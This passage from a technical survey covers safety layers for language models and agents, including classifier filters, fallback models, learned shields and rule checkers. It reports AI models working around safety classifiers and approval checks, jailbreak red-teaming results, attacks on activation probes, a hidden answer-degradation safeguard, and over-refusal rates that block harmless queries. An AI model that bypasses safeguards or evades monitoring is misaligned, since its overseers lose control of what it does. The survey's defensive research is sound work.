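Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak, here meaning one method that works for all eight questions. One serious failure is too few to rank the designs precisely. If the final system were as vulnerable as the one in the third row, we would expect about 1.7 failures in 198,000 independent attempts, and testers would find one or none about 48% of the time. Testers in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the third design either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial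 effort and automated tools.

### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

A layer that refuses very few queries can still be wrong most of the time when it refuses. Suppose the refusal rate is the measured 0.05%, and assume for illustration that users send 10 million queries, 1 in 100,000 is harmful, and the layer detects 95% of the harmful ones.

- Harmful queries: 10,000,000 / 100,000 = 100
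- True detections: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- All refusals: 0.0005 × 10,000,000 = 5,000
- False alarms: 5,000 − 95 = 4,905

There are about 52 false alarms for each true detection, so 98% of refusals block harmless queries. If 1 query in 10,000 were harmful, the same calculation would give 4,050 false alarms and 950 true detections, or about four to one. Cunningham and colleagues report only the total number of refusals, so we cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

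The example also shows why the first stage escalates exchanges instead of refusing them. The probe would escalate 550,000 of the 10 million queries, although only 100 are harmful. The second stage lets more than 99% of the escalated queries continue.

Catching the last few harmful queries can require refusing many harmless ones. Suppose the developers lowered the final threshold until the layer refused 10,000 queries instead of 5,000, and this caught three more harmful ones. The other 4,997 new refusals would be false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm the three queries could do and on what happens to the people who sent the other 4,997.

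### A weaker model as the backup

Anthropic made false alarms less disruptive in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train another), the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic argues that this is a far better experience for users than a refusal.

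The fallback depends on how people use the model. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the switch is automatic and the app shows the user which model answered. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the main programming interface instead blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can turn on the automatic fallback. For cybersecurity, detection again uses a probe followed by a separate classifier.

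Opus 4.8 has much the same role here as the backup policy in the Simplex architecture. But nobody has defined a recoverable set for Opus 4.8, which can also write harmful text. Anthropic justifies the fallback by arguing that if the classifiers catch every attempt at a cyberattack, an attacker gets no more help from Fable 5 than from Opus 4.8, which is already public.

The timing of the switch also differs. A Simplex module has to switch while the backup can still prevent an accident, whereas Fable 5's classifiers switch when the conversation contains enough signs of misuse. In ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting known software flaws, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. The fallback cannot undo what Fable 5 did in the earlier turns.

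Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and acknowledged that they would catch harmless requests. At launch, it let most biology and chemistry requests fall back to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist's question "What is protein?" triggered the fallback, although the same question soon received a normal answer.

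Early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. This could be consistent with the 0.05% per query for Constitutional Classifiers++, because a session can contain many queries. If each of 100 queries independently had a 0.05% chance of triggering the layer, it would trigger in 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ = 4.9% of such sessions. The comparison is rough, because Fable 5's classifiers cover more topics and Anthropic doesn't say how long its sessions are.

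Later models kept the fallback but used it less often. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, also hands flagged cybersecurity exchanges to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5 does, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5's checks cover files, search results and connected tools as well as the user's messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes the same biological safeguards as for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, and it produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

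### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 originally had another safeguard, for requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic planned to lower the quality of Fable 5's answers to these requests without telling the user, because it was concerned about speeding up competitors who might build equally risky systems without equal precautions.

Critics immediately worried that academic researchers could no longer measure the model's abilities or use it for public-interest research. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and wrote that a model that secretly becomes less intelligent is "categorically misaligned". Understanding AI reports that Anthropic gave in the day after the launch. Such requests now also fall back openly to an Opus model, and Anthropic revised the system card accordingly.

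A hidden safeguard of this kind is as much a safety layer as a visible one, since both replace one output with another. But a researcher who tests Fable 5 without knowing about the replacement will attribute the weaker answer to the model, much as the warehouse robot misjudged an action when its record of what it had done was wrong.

Even the visible fallback makes evaluation difficult. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark was 100%.

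### Classifier layers compared with shields

A classifier layer is a safety layer but not a shield, because it has neither an explicit model of its environment nor a formal safety requirement. The table compares classifier layers with shields.

| | Shield | Classifier layer |
|---|---|---|
| History available | The current state, or all past states, actions and choice probabilities | The text of the current conversation, plus activations if there is a probe |
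| Action controlled | Each action of the system | Whether the response continues, or which model writes it |
| Transition model | Explicit | None |
| Look-ahead | A fixed number of steps, or the whole task | None built in |
| Guarantee | A proof, if the model is correct | Error rates from tests |

The lack of look-ahead is partly deliberate. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the shared beginning towards 0.5, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. This is the probability that the text will end in harm, the kind of value that a search method such as InferenceGuard tries to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues wanted the probe to detect harm that is already present, so they gave the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores. This let the probe rate a harmless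 beginning as harmless with almost no penalty.

A text layer does not need look-ahead because it can always end the response. If the text so far is harmless, stopping there causes no harm, so the smallest achievable risk is zero and even a classical shield would let the model continue. A speeding car cannot stop instantly, so its shield has to intervene earlier.

However, averaging the probe's scores delays the stop. If the score jumps from −4 to 4, a plain average over 16 tokens, as used in training, takes nine tokens to rise above zero. The deployed system instead uses an average that gives recent tokens more weight. If users receive the text as the model writes it, they may already have the tokens written during the delay.

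The lack of a transition model matters more. The program can compute how a token changes the text, but the harm depends on what somebody does with the text afterward. The same explanation of a toxin can help a student or a poisoner. A shield would need probabilities for these outcomes, but the classifier has only learned to imitate labels, which reflect somebody's judgement of such outcomes.

A classifier layer also does not add up risk across conversations, so it cannot enforce a limit on the total. To partly compensate, Anthropic retains all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days and uses it to look for misuse that spans many requests.

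The guarantees differ most when somebody tries to defeat the layer. A correct classical shield works even if the policy beneath it is hostile, whereas an error rate measured on one set of attacks may not apply to the next. Anthropic expects Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but does not expect them to be perfectly robust. It hopes to detect any successful method before attackers can use it widely.

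A model may also work around its own safeguards. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Anthropic describes these as attempts to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of the model's own.

### A limit on filters weaker than the model

More training data can improve a classifier, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this has a limit for filters that use less computation than the model they guard and have no access to its internals. Their main result is, roughly, that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there are a language model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

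A prompt's harmful meaning may emerge only after a long calculation. If the calculation takes the model ten seconds and the filter has only a tenth of a second, the filter cannot recover that meaning. The proof relies on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption that some puzzles are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computing time to solve.

The filter receives different inputs but does not have enough time to tell them apart, whereas the shield in the courtyard theorem received the same input from a safe policy and a reckless one.

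A faster computer or a larger filter could therefore get around the first theorem. But if the filter is as capable as the model, its developers have to make sure that the filter itself is safe. Ball and colleagues ask why developers who can do that wouldn't just use the filter in place of the model.

Ball and colleagues prove that such a model exists, not that Claude or any other deployed model is like this. They acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, thieves stole more than 60 million dollars from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical edge case. The result rules out a proof that prompt filters that use little compute work for every model, but it doesn't measure how often these filters fail in practice.

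A second theorem shows that an output filter can fail to distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones even when it has more computing time than the model. The theorem assumes that neither the filter nor the model has access to the judge that decides what is harmful. The judge represents consequences in the world. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. If a reader could easily recognise the harm in the text, an output filter would be simple to build and the theorem would not apply.

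They conclude that filters outside the model cannot ensure safety, and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement.

### How far a probe gets around the limit

The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ falls outside the main theorem because it has access to the model's activations. Once the model has completed the ten-second calculation, the result must be present in its activations to affect the response. The probe may be able to detect the result there without repeating the calculation. A check that needs very little compute can then use the work of a much more capable model.

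This removes one obstacle but is not a guarantee. A linear probe can detect harm only if the network represents it in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, and the untrusted model in the theorem could represent a harmful request in some other form. Anthropic says that attackers find internal representations much harder to manipulate than outputs. Its tests support this for the attacks people tried, but an adaptive attack described in the previous section still succeeded about half the time against a barrier on the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B.

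The second classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so it cannot catch a harmful exchange that the probe fails to escalate. It can also override a correct score from the probe. Suppose the final threshold is zero, the probe gives a harmful exchange a score of 3, and the classifier, which has only the text, gives it −4. The final score is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 4 = −0.15, which is below the threshold, so the response continues.

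Probes help less with harm that the model does not represent internally. If Claude wrote a business plan and nothing in its network represented the plan's harmful effects, a probe would have nothing to detect.

Like the constraints on activations in the previous section, a probe works with only one network. When Anthropic tested similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it could use the same external classifier for both but had to train a separate probe for each model.

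## How are safety layers built for language models that act through tools?

A safety layer around a chatbot can end a response at any point without doing harm, so it doesn't need to look ahead. A layer around a language model that acts through tools does need to, because stopping the model won't undo an email it has sent, a bill it has paid or a folder it has deleted. Stopping can also cause harm, for example if the model has switched off an old server and not yet started the new one. And a series of steps can end badly even though each step looks acceptable. Researchers designed shields for problems of this kind.

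*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a shopping agent's cart holds seven items worth $469.89, the user's budget is $50, and the agent can remove five items before checkout. The table shows what Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, removed. The last column, calculated from the prices, gives the lowest total the agent could still have reached at checkout.

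| Price of item removed (dollars) | Cart total | Lowest total still possible |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 469.89 | 31.46 |
| 68.50 | 401.39 | 31.46 |
| 23.95 | 377.44 | 31.46 |
| 14.47 | 362.97 | 50.99 |
| 34.00 | 328.97 | 118.98 |
| 209.99 | 118.98 | 118.98 |

After the third removal, the two cheapest items left cost $50.99 together, and the agent can no longer meet the budget. A layer has to block that removal to prevent the failure. A layer that judged each action by its immediate effect would allow all five removals, because each one brings the total closer to the budget.

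### The safety value

Pandya and colleagues describe the agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The state is the actual condition of the world, such as a bank balance or the position of a car, and the agent receives a text description of it. The agent's action is a piece of text such as "steer left", which another program turns into a steering command. Instead of a reward, the researchers define a margin that measures how far the world is from failure. The margin is positive before a failure and negative once it has happened. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cart total. The margin depends on outcomes, so nobody has to decide which words are harmful.

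The safety value of a situation z is the best result that any policy could achieve from there, if the closest approach to failure is what counts:

V(z) = the maximum over all policies of (the minimum margin at any future time)

Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle (the distances here are invented). If it drives straight on, its margins over the next steps are 5, 2 and −1 metres. If it turns now, they are 5, 3 and 4. The safety value is 3, the larger of the two minimums. Now suppose the car drives straight for one step before turning, and the best margins it can then achieve are 2, −0.5 and 1. The safety value is now −0.5, which means the car can no longer avoid a crash, even though it is still 2 metres from the obstacle.

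In the shopping test, only the total at checkout counts, so the safety value is 50 minus the last column of the table. It stays at 18.54 for the first two removals and falls to −0.99 after the third.

As with the risk values behind a shield, a recursion links each value to the next:

Q(z, a) = min(margin after action a, average of V over the situations that may follow)

V(z) is the largest Q(z, a) over all actions. The layer allows an action if its Q is above zero and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the largest Q, so Q provides both the check and the backup policy. If the values are exact and nothing is random, the layer intervenes only when the agent's action would make failure unavoidable.

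The average in the formula weakens this when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads to a value of 2 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. The average is 1.3, so the layer may allow the action even though it makes failure unavoidable one time in ten. This problem does not arise in Pandya and colleagues' driving test because the car's motion is not random.

### Training a layer on outcomes

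Computing these values exactly requires the true state and the rules by which it changes. Pandya and colleagues instead train a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate the values from the text description. They use reinforcement learning in a simulator to turn the model's scores for possible next tokens into Q-values. The best-scoring token then gives the backup's action, and the sign of a score indicates whether an action is safe.

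They made three changes to the usual training method:

- The world changes only when the agent acts, so the new margin counts only for the marker that ends the agent's text. All earlier tokens keep the old margin.
- With more than 128,000 tokens to choose from, training for safety alone would probably produce gibberish. The model may therefore choose only among the likeliest tokens, which together have 90% of the original model's probability. The usual penalty for departing from the original model would have interfered with the sign of the scores.
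- The recursion includes a discount factor of 0.99, because standard training methods may not converge without one.

Training took 66 hours on a single graphics card for the driving test and 150 hours for the shopping test.

### The driving tests

In an experiment by Pandya and colleagues, a simulated car moves at a constant 10 metres per second past two obstacles. Every half second, the driver reads a description of the car's position and chooses left, straight or right. The researchers first let several candidate backup policies drive alone.

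| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy with access to the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained to copy that policy's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| Pandya and colleagues' layer | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The first driver serves as an upper bound, and the second learned from information that would rarely be available in practice. GPT-5 and GPT-4o were not trained for this task, and GPT-5 had little time for reasoning, so the table may understate what general models can do.

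The layer's own errors were mostly failures to catch dangerous actions. It wrongly rejected only 1% of the actions from which the best policy could have recovered, but it detected just 56% of the actions from which its backup policy would fail.

Pandya and colleagues then placed their layer around three Llama models of different sizes, without retraining it for each. They compared it with a version of Llama Guard, a classifier layer, that they had trained to predict whether the next action would immediately cause a crash. This version had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger. The cars it protected reached the goal no more often than cars without a layer. The researchers' own layer had the highest success rate with all three models.

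Adding a backup policy to Llama Guard hardly helped, even when the backup was the second driver in the table, which drove well on its own. Llama Guard reacted only when the next action would cause a crash, and by then the car was often too close to steer away. The backup has to take over earlier, as it does in the Simplex architecture.

### Replacing an action instead of refusing it

Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A moving car keeps moving if its software blocks a steering command. If a layer blocked every removal in the shopping test, the cart would still hold $469.89 worth of goods at checkout. Where doing nothing is unsafe, the layer needs to replace the rejected action with a better one.

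A layer that replaces actions can also cause harm by mistake, because it may carry out an action the agent never proposed. There is little evidence that it can choose well outside driving. The shopping test used only eight starting carts. The trained layer met the budget with seven of them, as did GPT-4o without special training, while the untrained Llama models met it with four or five.

In another driving test, the layer could only advise a simulated human driver, played by a second language model. It raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2% with an ordinary driver, and from 26.4% to 41.6% with one who followed only advice that sounded urgent. The layer received the correct direction each time, so the test mainly measured the timing and wording of its advice.

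Pandya and colleagues name two limits of their method. It needs a simulator that reliably shows whether a run ends in failure, and many kinds of agent have no such simulator. Each trained layer also enforces one fixed safety requirement, so a user with a different requirement needs a new layer.

### Learning a Markov chain from logged runs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, use records of how an agent usually behaves. In their main example, a household robot is cooking dinner when the user asks it to fetch a parcel from the porch. The robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Their method works in four steps:

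1. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a symbolic state, so three conditions give at most eight states.
2. A program translates logged runs into these states and counts the transitions. If 31 of 184 visits to one state led directly to another, the estimated probability of that transition is about 17%.
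3. A model checker computes, for each state, the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state.
4. While the robot works, the program looks up its current state and raises an alert if the probability of staying safe is below a threshold.

An event that never occurred in the log may still happen, so the program adds one to the count of every transition that the engineers consider possible. For a state with 30 visits and three possible successors, an unobserved transition gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%, instead of zero.

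The result is a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices. If the policy is fixed, one can average over its actions in each state:

P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a), summed over the actions a

The chain is enough to calculate how likely this policy is to reach an unsafe state. Here is an example with three states and invented numbers. The stove is on throughout, and the three states are that the robot is in the kitchen, that it is away, and that the pot has burned, which can happen but might not.

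- In the kitchen, the robot leaves with probability 0.2 at each step.
- When it is away, it returns with probability 0.5. If it stays away instead, the pot burns with probability 0.2.

From "away", the chain moves to "burnt" with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, stays in "away" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and moves to "kitchen" with probability 0.5. We can then calculate the probability of staying safe by working backwards from the end of the task.

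| Steps left | Robot in the kitchen | Robot away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.86 = 0.956 | 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.86 = 0.834 |

With three steps left and a threshold of 0.9, the program raises no alert while the robot is in the kitchen, but raises one as soon as the robot leaves.

### What the chain leaves out

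The chain gives the probability of moving from "away" to "burnt" as 0.1 but doesn't record that this is 0.5 × 0.2, so it doesn't show that the robot could remove the danger by going back at once. A shield's V_min for the "away" state would be zero, because a robot that always returned and then stayed would never burn the pot. The chain gives the risk of the robot's usual behaviour, which is enough to raise an alert but not to choose a better action.

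The estimates also become outdated when the policy changes. Suppose a new language model or a new prompt makes the robot leave the kitchen with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2. With three steps left, its true probability of staying safe in the kitchen is now 0.892, which is below the threshold, but the program still uses 0.956 and raises no alert. A shield's transition probabilities would still be correct, because neither the stove nor the pot has changed. A new task can also change the robot's behaviour. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues call their method policy-agnostic because it works with any kind of policy, but engineers still have to learn a new chain for each policy. If an alert makes the robot behave more safely, the chain may then overstate the risk.

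Finally, the method assumes that the future depends only on the current symbolic state. With the three conditions above, a robot that left one minute ago is in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, although the second is much closer to breaking the ten-minute rule. The researchers solve this for traffic laws by adding a countdown to the state. They acknowledge that a chain with badly chosen conditions can give wrong risk estimates no matter how much data it uses.

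### ProbGuard's results

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. They tried two responses to an alert. In the first, the program stops the run. In the second, it adds a warning to the agent's prompt, and the agent decides what to do next.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 40.63% | 59.38% |
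| Stop, 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn, 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe runs, but the agent completed less than a fifth as many tasks as before. Warning the agent led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping the run at a threshold of 0.5. However, the agent can ignore a warning, so this version is less of a safety layer than the one that stops the run.

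The method was also tested on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. The program gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but in three scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. The longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 0.7, at which the program also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

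The results above have no formal guarantee because each chain came from only 30 recorded runs. The researchers calculate that they would need between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving to be 95% confident that an estimated probability is off by at most 0.1. For a stronger guarantee on the household tasks, they would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

### Rules for single actions

Engineers can also write explicit rules for what an agent may not do. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small programming language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money (trigger) and the recipient is not a verified family member (condition), AgentSpec asks the user to confirm (response). It can also stop the run, carry out a preset action or ask the language model to reconsider. AgentSpec needs no probabilities,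 and anyone can read the rule that caused an intervention.

In tests with a household robot, hand-written rules stopped it from completing any hazardous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. In a test with risky programming requests, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run. In 58 of the 89 unflagged cases, the agent had not written the flaw it was asked for. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the results show that rules can cover known risks, but not how well they handle unexpected ones. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught about 71% of the household hazards and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

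*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) extracts rules from documents such as company handbooks and the EU AI Act. A language model translates the rules into temporal logic, the notation used for the water tank. Before each action, a second agent retrieves the relevant rules and checks the action against them using tools and program code. Some extracted rules may be wrong or unimportant, so each rule has a weight learned from data. Suppose an action breaks one rule, and not acting breaks none. If the rule's weight is 2, the system calculates probabilities of 0.12 for acting and 0.88 for not acting, and blocks the action. If the weight is 0.1, the probabilities are 0.475 and 0.525, and a tolerance of 0.1 for the difference between them would allow the action.

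These probabilities measure how well an action fits the rules, not how likely it is to cause harm. ShieldAgent is not a shield in the sense used here because it has no model of what happens after an action. In the paper's tests, it found 90.1% of rule violations, with a false positive rate of 4.8%.

Rules can also help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases in which an unsafe action would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to complete. The paper reports that blocking such actions raised both safety and task success. Other systems mix rules with learned judgement. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines code that checks facts with a model that estimates whether an action complies with a policy, and returns feedback so the agent can revise its plan.

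### Checking whole sequences of actions

A rule that checks each action separately misses harm that builds up over several actions. Suppose an agent is forbidden to upload servers.csv, but it copies the file to notes.csv and uploads the copy. A rule that only blocks uploads of servers.csv allows both steps. *Tether* (2026) closes this gap with a rule that forbids uploading any file that the agent copied from a protected one and has not rewritten since. The rule is easy to enforce if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files. If the agent types commands into a general-purpose terminal, the program enforcing the rule can check only the text of each command, so enforcement is only approximate.

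*VIGIL* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its rules can refer to the order of an agent's actions and to anything earlier in the run. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, checks every decision against them. Such rules account for the past, as the classical shield does for the valve in the water tank, but they do not compute what may happen next. This is enough for the copied file, because the agent can safely leave it where it is. It would not be enough for the shopping cart unless someone had worked out in advance which removals make the budget unreachable.

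Existing tests reveal little about how much rules on sequences of actions help. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that common security benchmarks for agents mostly lack approvals, timestamps and changes of state. On these benchmarks, a simple list of forbidden keywords would give the same results as the rules.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company concluded that checking individual actions was no longer enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A persistent model may also find gaps in an approval system and use them to get around it.

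OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews the whole run so far. If it detects signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. When the company replayed a small number of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. The replays could not reproduce the original runs exactly. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and the company has been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It gives no figures for how often the monitor misses an unwanted action or pauses harmless work.

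## Which assumptions behind safety guarantees fail for language models?

The shield for the hot-water tank comes with a proof, unlike the layers in the previous section, which mostly come with test results. The proof depends on five assumptions, and the example of an agent that pays a company's invoices shows how well they hold for language models.

A program can have the full text of a request and still lack the information to tell whether it is honest, because a fraudster can use the same words as an honest sender. Suppose the agent reads invoices that arrive by email, compares them with the company's orders and pays them through a banking tool. It then receives an email in a regular supplier's name announcing a new bank account, which either the supplier or a fraudster may have written. A chat model can face the same problem when a user asks it to write an email telling customers about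 new bank details.

| Assumption | Water tank | Chat model | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant state is observed | Yes, by a sensor | The text is, the user's identity is not | The text and the bank balance are, the sender's identity is not |
| Unsafe states can be listed | Yes, empty or overflowing | For a few kinds of harm | Partly, in terms of money |
| Transitions are known and stable | Within fixed bounds | Only for the text itself | For the banking software, not for people |
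| A safe action always exists | Yes, from a safe start | Usually, because it can stop writing | Not when a payment is urgent |
| The layer sees every action | Yes | Every word, but not what people do with it | Only if no other route leads to the bank |

### Who sent the email?

A shield for a POMDP has to work without knowing the true state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) do this by keeping a list of all the states the world might be in and updating it after each action and observation. The shield allows an action only if, whatever the next observation is, some policy could still avoid every bad state with certainty. Carr and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that whether such a policy exists depends only on which states are possible, so engineers need to know what can happen but not how likely it is.

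For the invoice agent, the list starts with two states, "genuine" and "fraudulent". The shield blocks payment to the new account because "fraudulent" is on the list. It allows the agent to call the supplier on the number in the company's own records. If only the real supplier could answer that call and confirm the account, a confirmation removes "fraudulent" from the list, and the agent may pay. But if a fraudster might have taken over the phone line, however unlikely that is, "fraudulent" stays on the list and the agent can never pay.

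This shield can also take a long time to compute. Finding a policy that avoids the bad states and reaches a goal is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the model, although Carr and colleagues note that practical methods exist.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026) found the list-based shield too conservative for some problems, so *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* reintroduces probabilities. They assume that engineers know exactly how actions change the world but have to estimate from labelled examples how often a sensor or classifier is wrong. Each error rate gets a confidence interval. The method starts with an ordinary shield, which assumes the state is visible. It then allows an action only if the ordinary shield would allow it with probability at least β for every set of error rates within the intervals.

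Suppose 2% of emails announcing a new account are fraudulent, and a trained checker labels each one "normal" or "suspicious". From past examples, the company estimates that the checker calls 90% to 96% of genuine emails normal, and 5% to 20% of fraudulent ones. If an email gets the label "normal", the highest probability of fraud that fits these intervals is

0.02 × 0.20 / (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.90) = 0.0045

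Payment is therefore safe with probability at least 0.9955. The shield allows it if β = 0.99 but requires the agent to call first if β = 0.999.

Now suppose fraudsters learn to write better emails, and the checker labels 90% of them normal. The probability that an email labeled "normal" is fraudulent rises to about 2%, but the shield still calculates 0.45% and allows the payment. Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee holds only while the true error rates lie within the intervals.

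Their intervals do stay valid if the agent starts dealing with riskier suppliers, because it will meet more fraud but the checker's error rate on each type of email stays the same. Shields based on conformal prediction, such as the one in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, are less robust to this kind of change. Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single guess with a set of guesses that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Scarbro and Mangal point out that this probability may no longer be right once a new policy changes which states the agent visits.

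The shield was tested on four small simulated problems, none of which involved a language model. In one, an aircraft has to follow the centre line of a runway using a camera. The version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and a faster version, which samples possible beliefs, has no such guarantee.

Pandya and colleagues built a safety layer for language-model agents in a POMDP. They say the hidden state can include how much risk a user is willing to take. They have no proof, however, that the layer estimates the danger correctly.

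### What counts as harm?

The company wants the agent never to pay a fraudster, but no program can check at the moment of payment whether the recipient is one. A program can check that an employee has confirmed the account by phone. However, this check would not stop a payment to a real supplier who bills for goods that never arrived.

*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the formal-methods company Galois, argues that systems normally lack a good formal specification. Once engineers have one, the essay argues, verifying the system is "not difficult, merely expensive". Compilers and the cores of operating systems have such specifications, but the essay describes them as a small and unrepresentative niche.

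Agents have an advantage over chat models here, because some of their failures are measurable outcomes. Pandya and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant that must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. The invoice company could similarly limit its agent to sending a total of £5,000 a day to accounts that the company first paid less than 90 days ago. This rule limits how quickly the company can lose money to new accounts, though it doesn't prevent fraud.

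For a chat model, even a list of bad outcomes is hard to write. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) uses the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so whether a response does harm depends on where it ends up. The learned cost scores described earlier stand in for such a list.

### Probabilities that depend on other people

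A program can compute exactly how the text changes when a language model adds a token, and the banking software is nearly as predictable. But the fraud rate depends partly on what the safety layer lets through, because a fraudster who succeeds once will probably try again. A company that measured a rate of 2% last year therefore can't rely on it this year.

Engineers can avoid estimating such rates by treating the sender as an opponent who may send any email at any time, which is how the classical shield already treats its environment. They still have to decide what the opponent can do, and the more they let it do, the fewer payments the shield can allow.

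| What the opponent can do | Evidence that still counts | Payments the shield can allow |
|---|---|---|
| Send any email | Phone calls and company records | Recorded orders, to accounts in the records or confirmed by phone |
| Also answer the supplier's phone | Company records | Recorded orders, to accounts in the records |
| Also change the company's records | None | None |

The first row may suit a small company that trusts its employees and phone lines, but the guarantee doesn't apply if either is untrustworthy. The third row protects against a dishonest bookkeeper, but its agent can't pay anything, which makes it useless. Web pages raise the same question of trust, since a page's author may have written instructions for the agent.

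Pandya and colleagues use a single estimate of the state. In a footnote, they mention a worst-case version of their method, which would require an action to be safe in every state the text might describe. That version leads to a well-studied calculation in control theory.

Engineers also need to know less when they describe the state more coarsely. The agent's emails can vary in countless ways, but a payment layer may need only three yes-or-no conditions: whether an order exists, whether the payment amount matches it, and whether someone has confirmed the account. These give eight states, and the engineers can add the amount already sent that day. Carr and colleagues prove that such a model, like the water tank's abstraction, may include impossible transitions as long as it includes every possible one.

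The coarse state leaves out differences that matter. An account confirmed yesterday and one confirmed three years ago both count as "confirmed", although the older one may have closed since. A sound model has to allow for the possibility that either account has closed, so the shield may require a new call for each payment. ProbGuard already uses this kind of coarse state with language-model agents.

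### When waiting is also dangerous

A shield whose only task is to prevent fraud could leave every invoice unpaid. Carr and colleagues note that such shields may block all actions and leave the system stuck. They therefore also specify goal states, such as "invoice settled", and the shield keeps the agent out of states from which it might never reach a goal.

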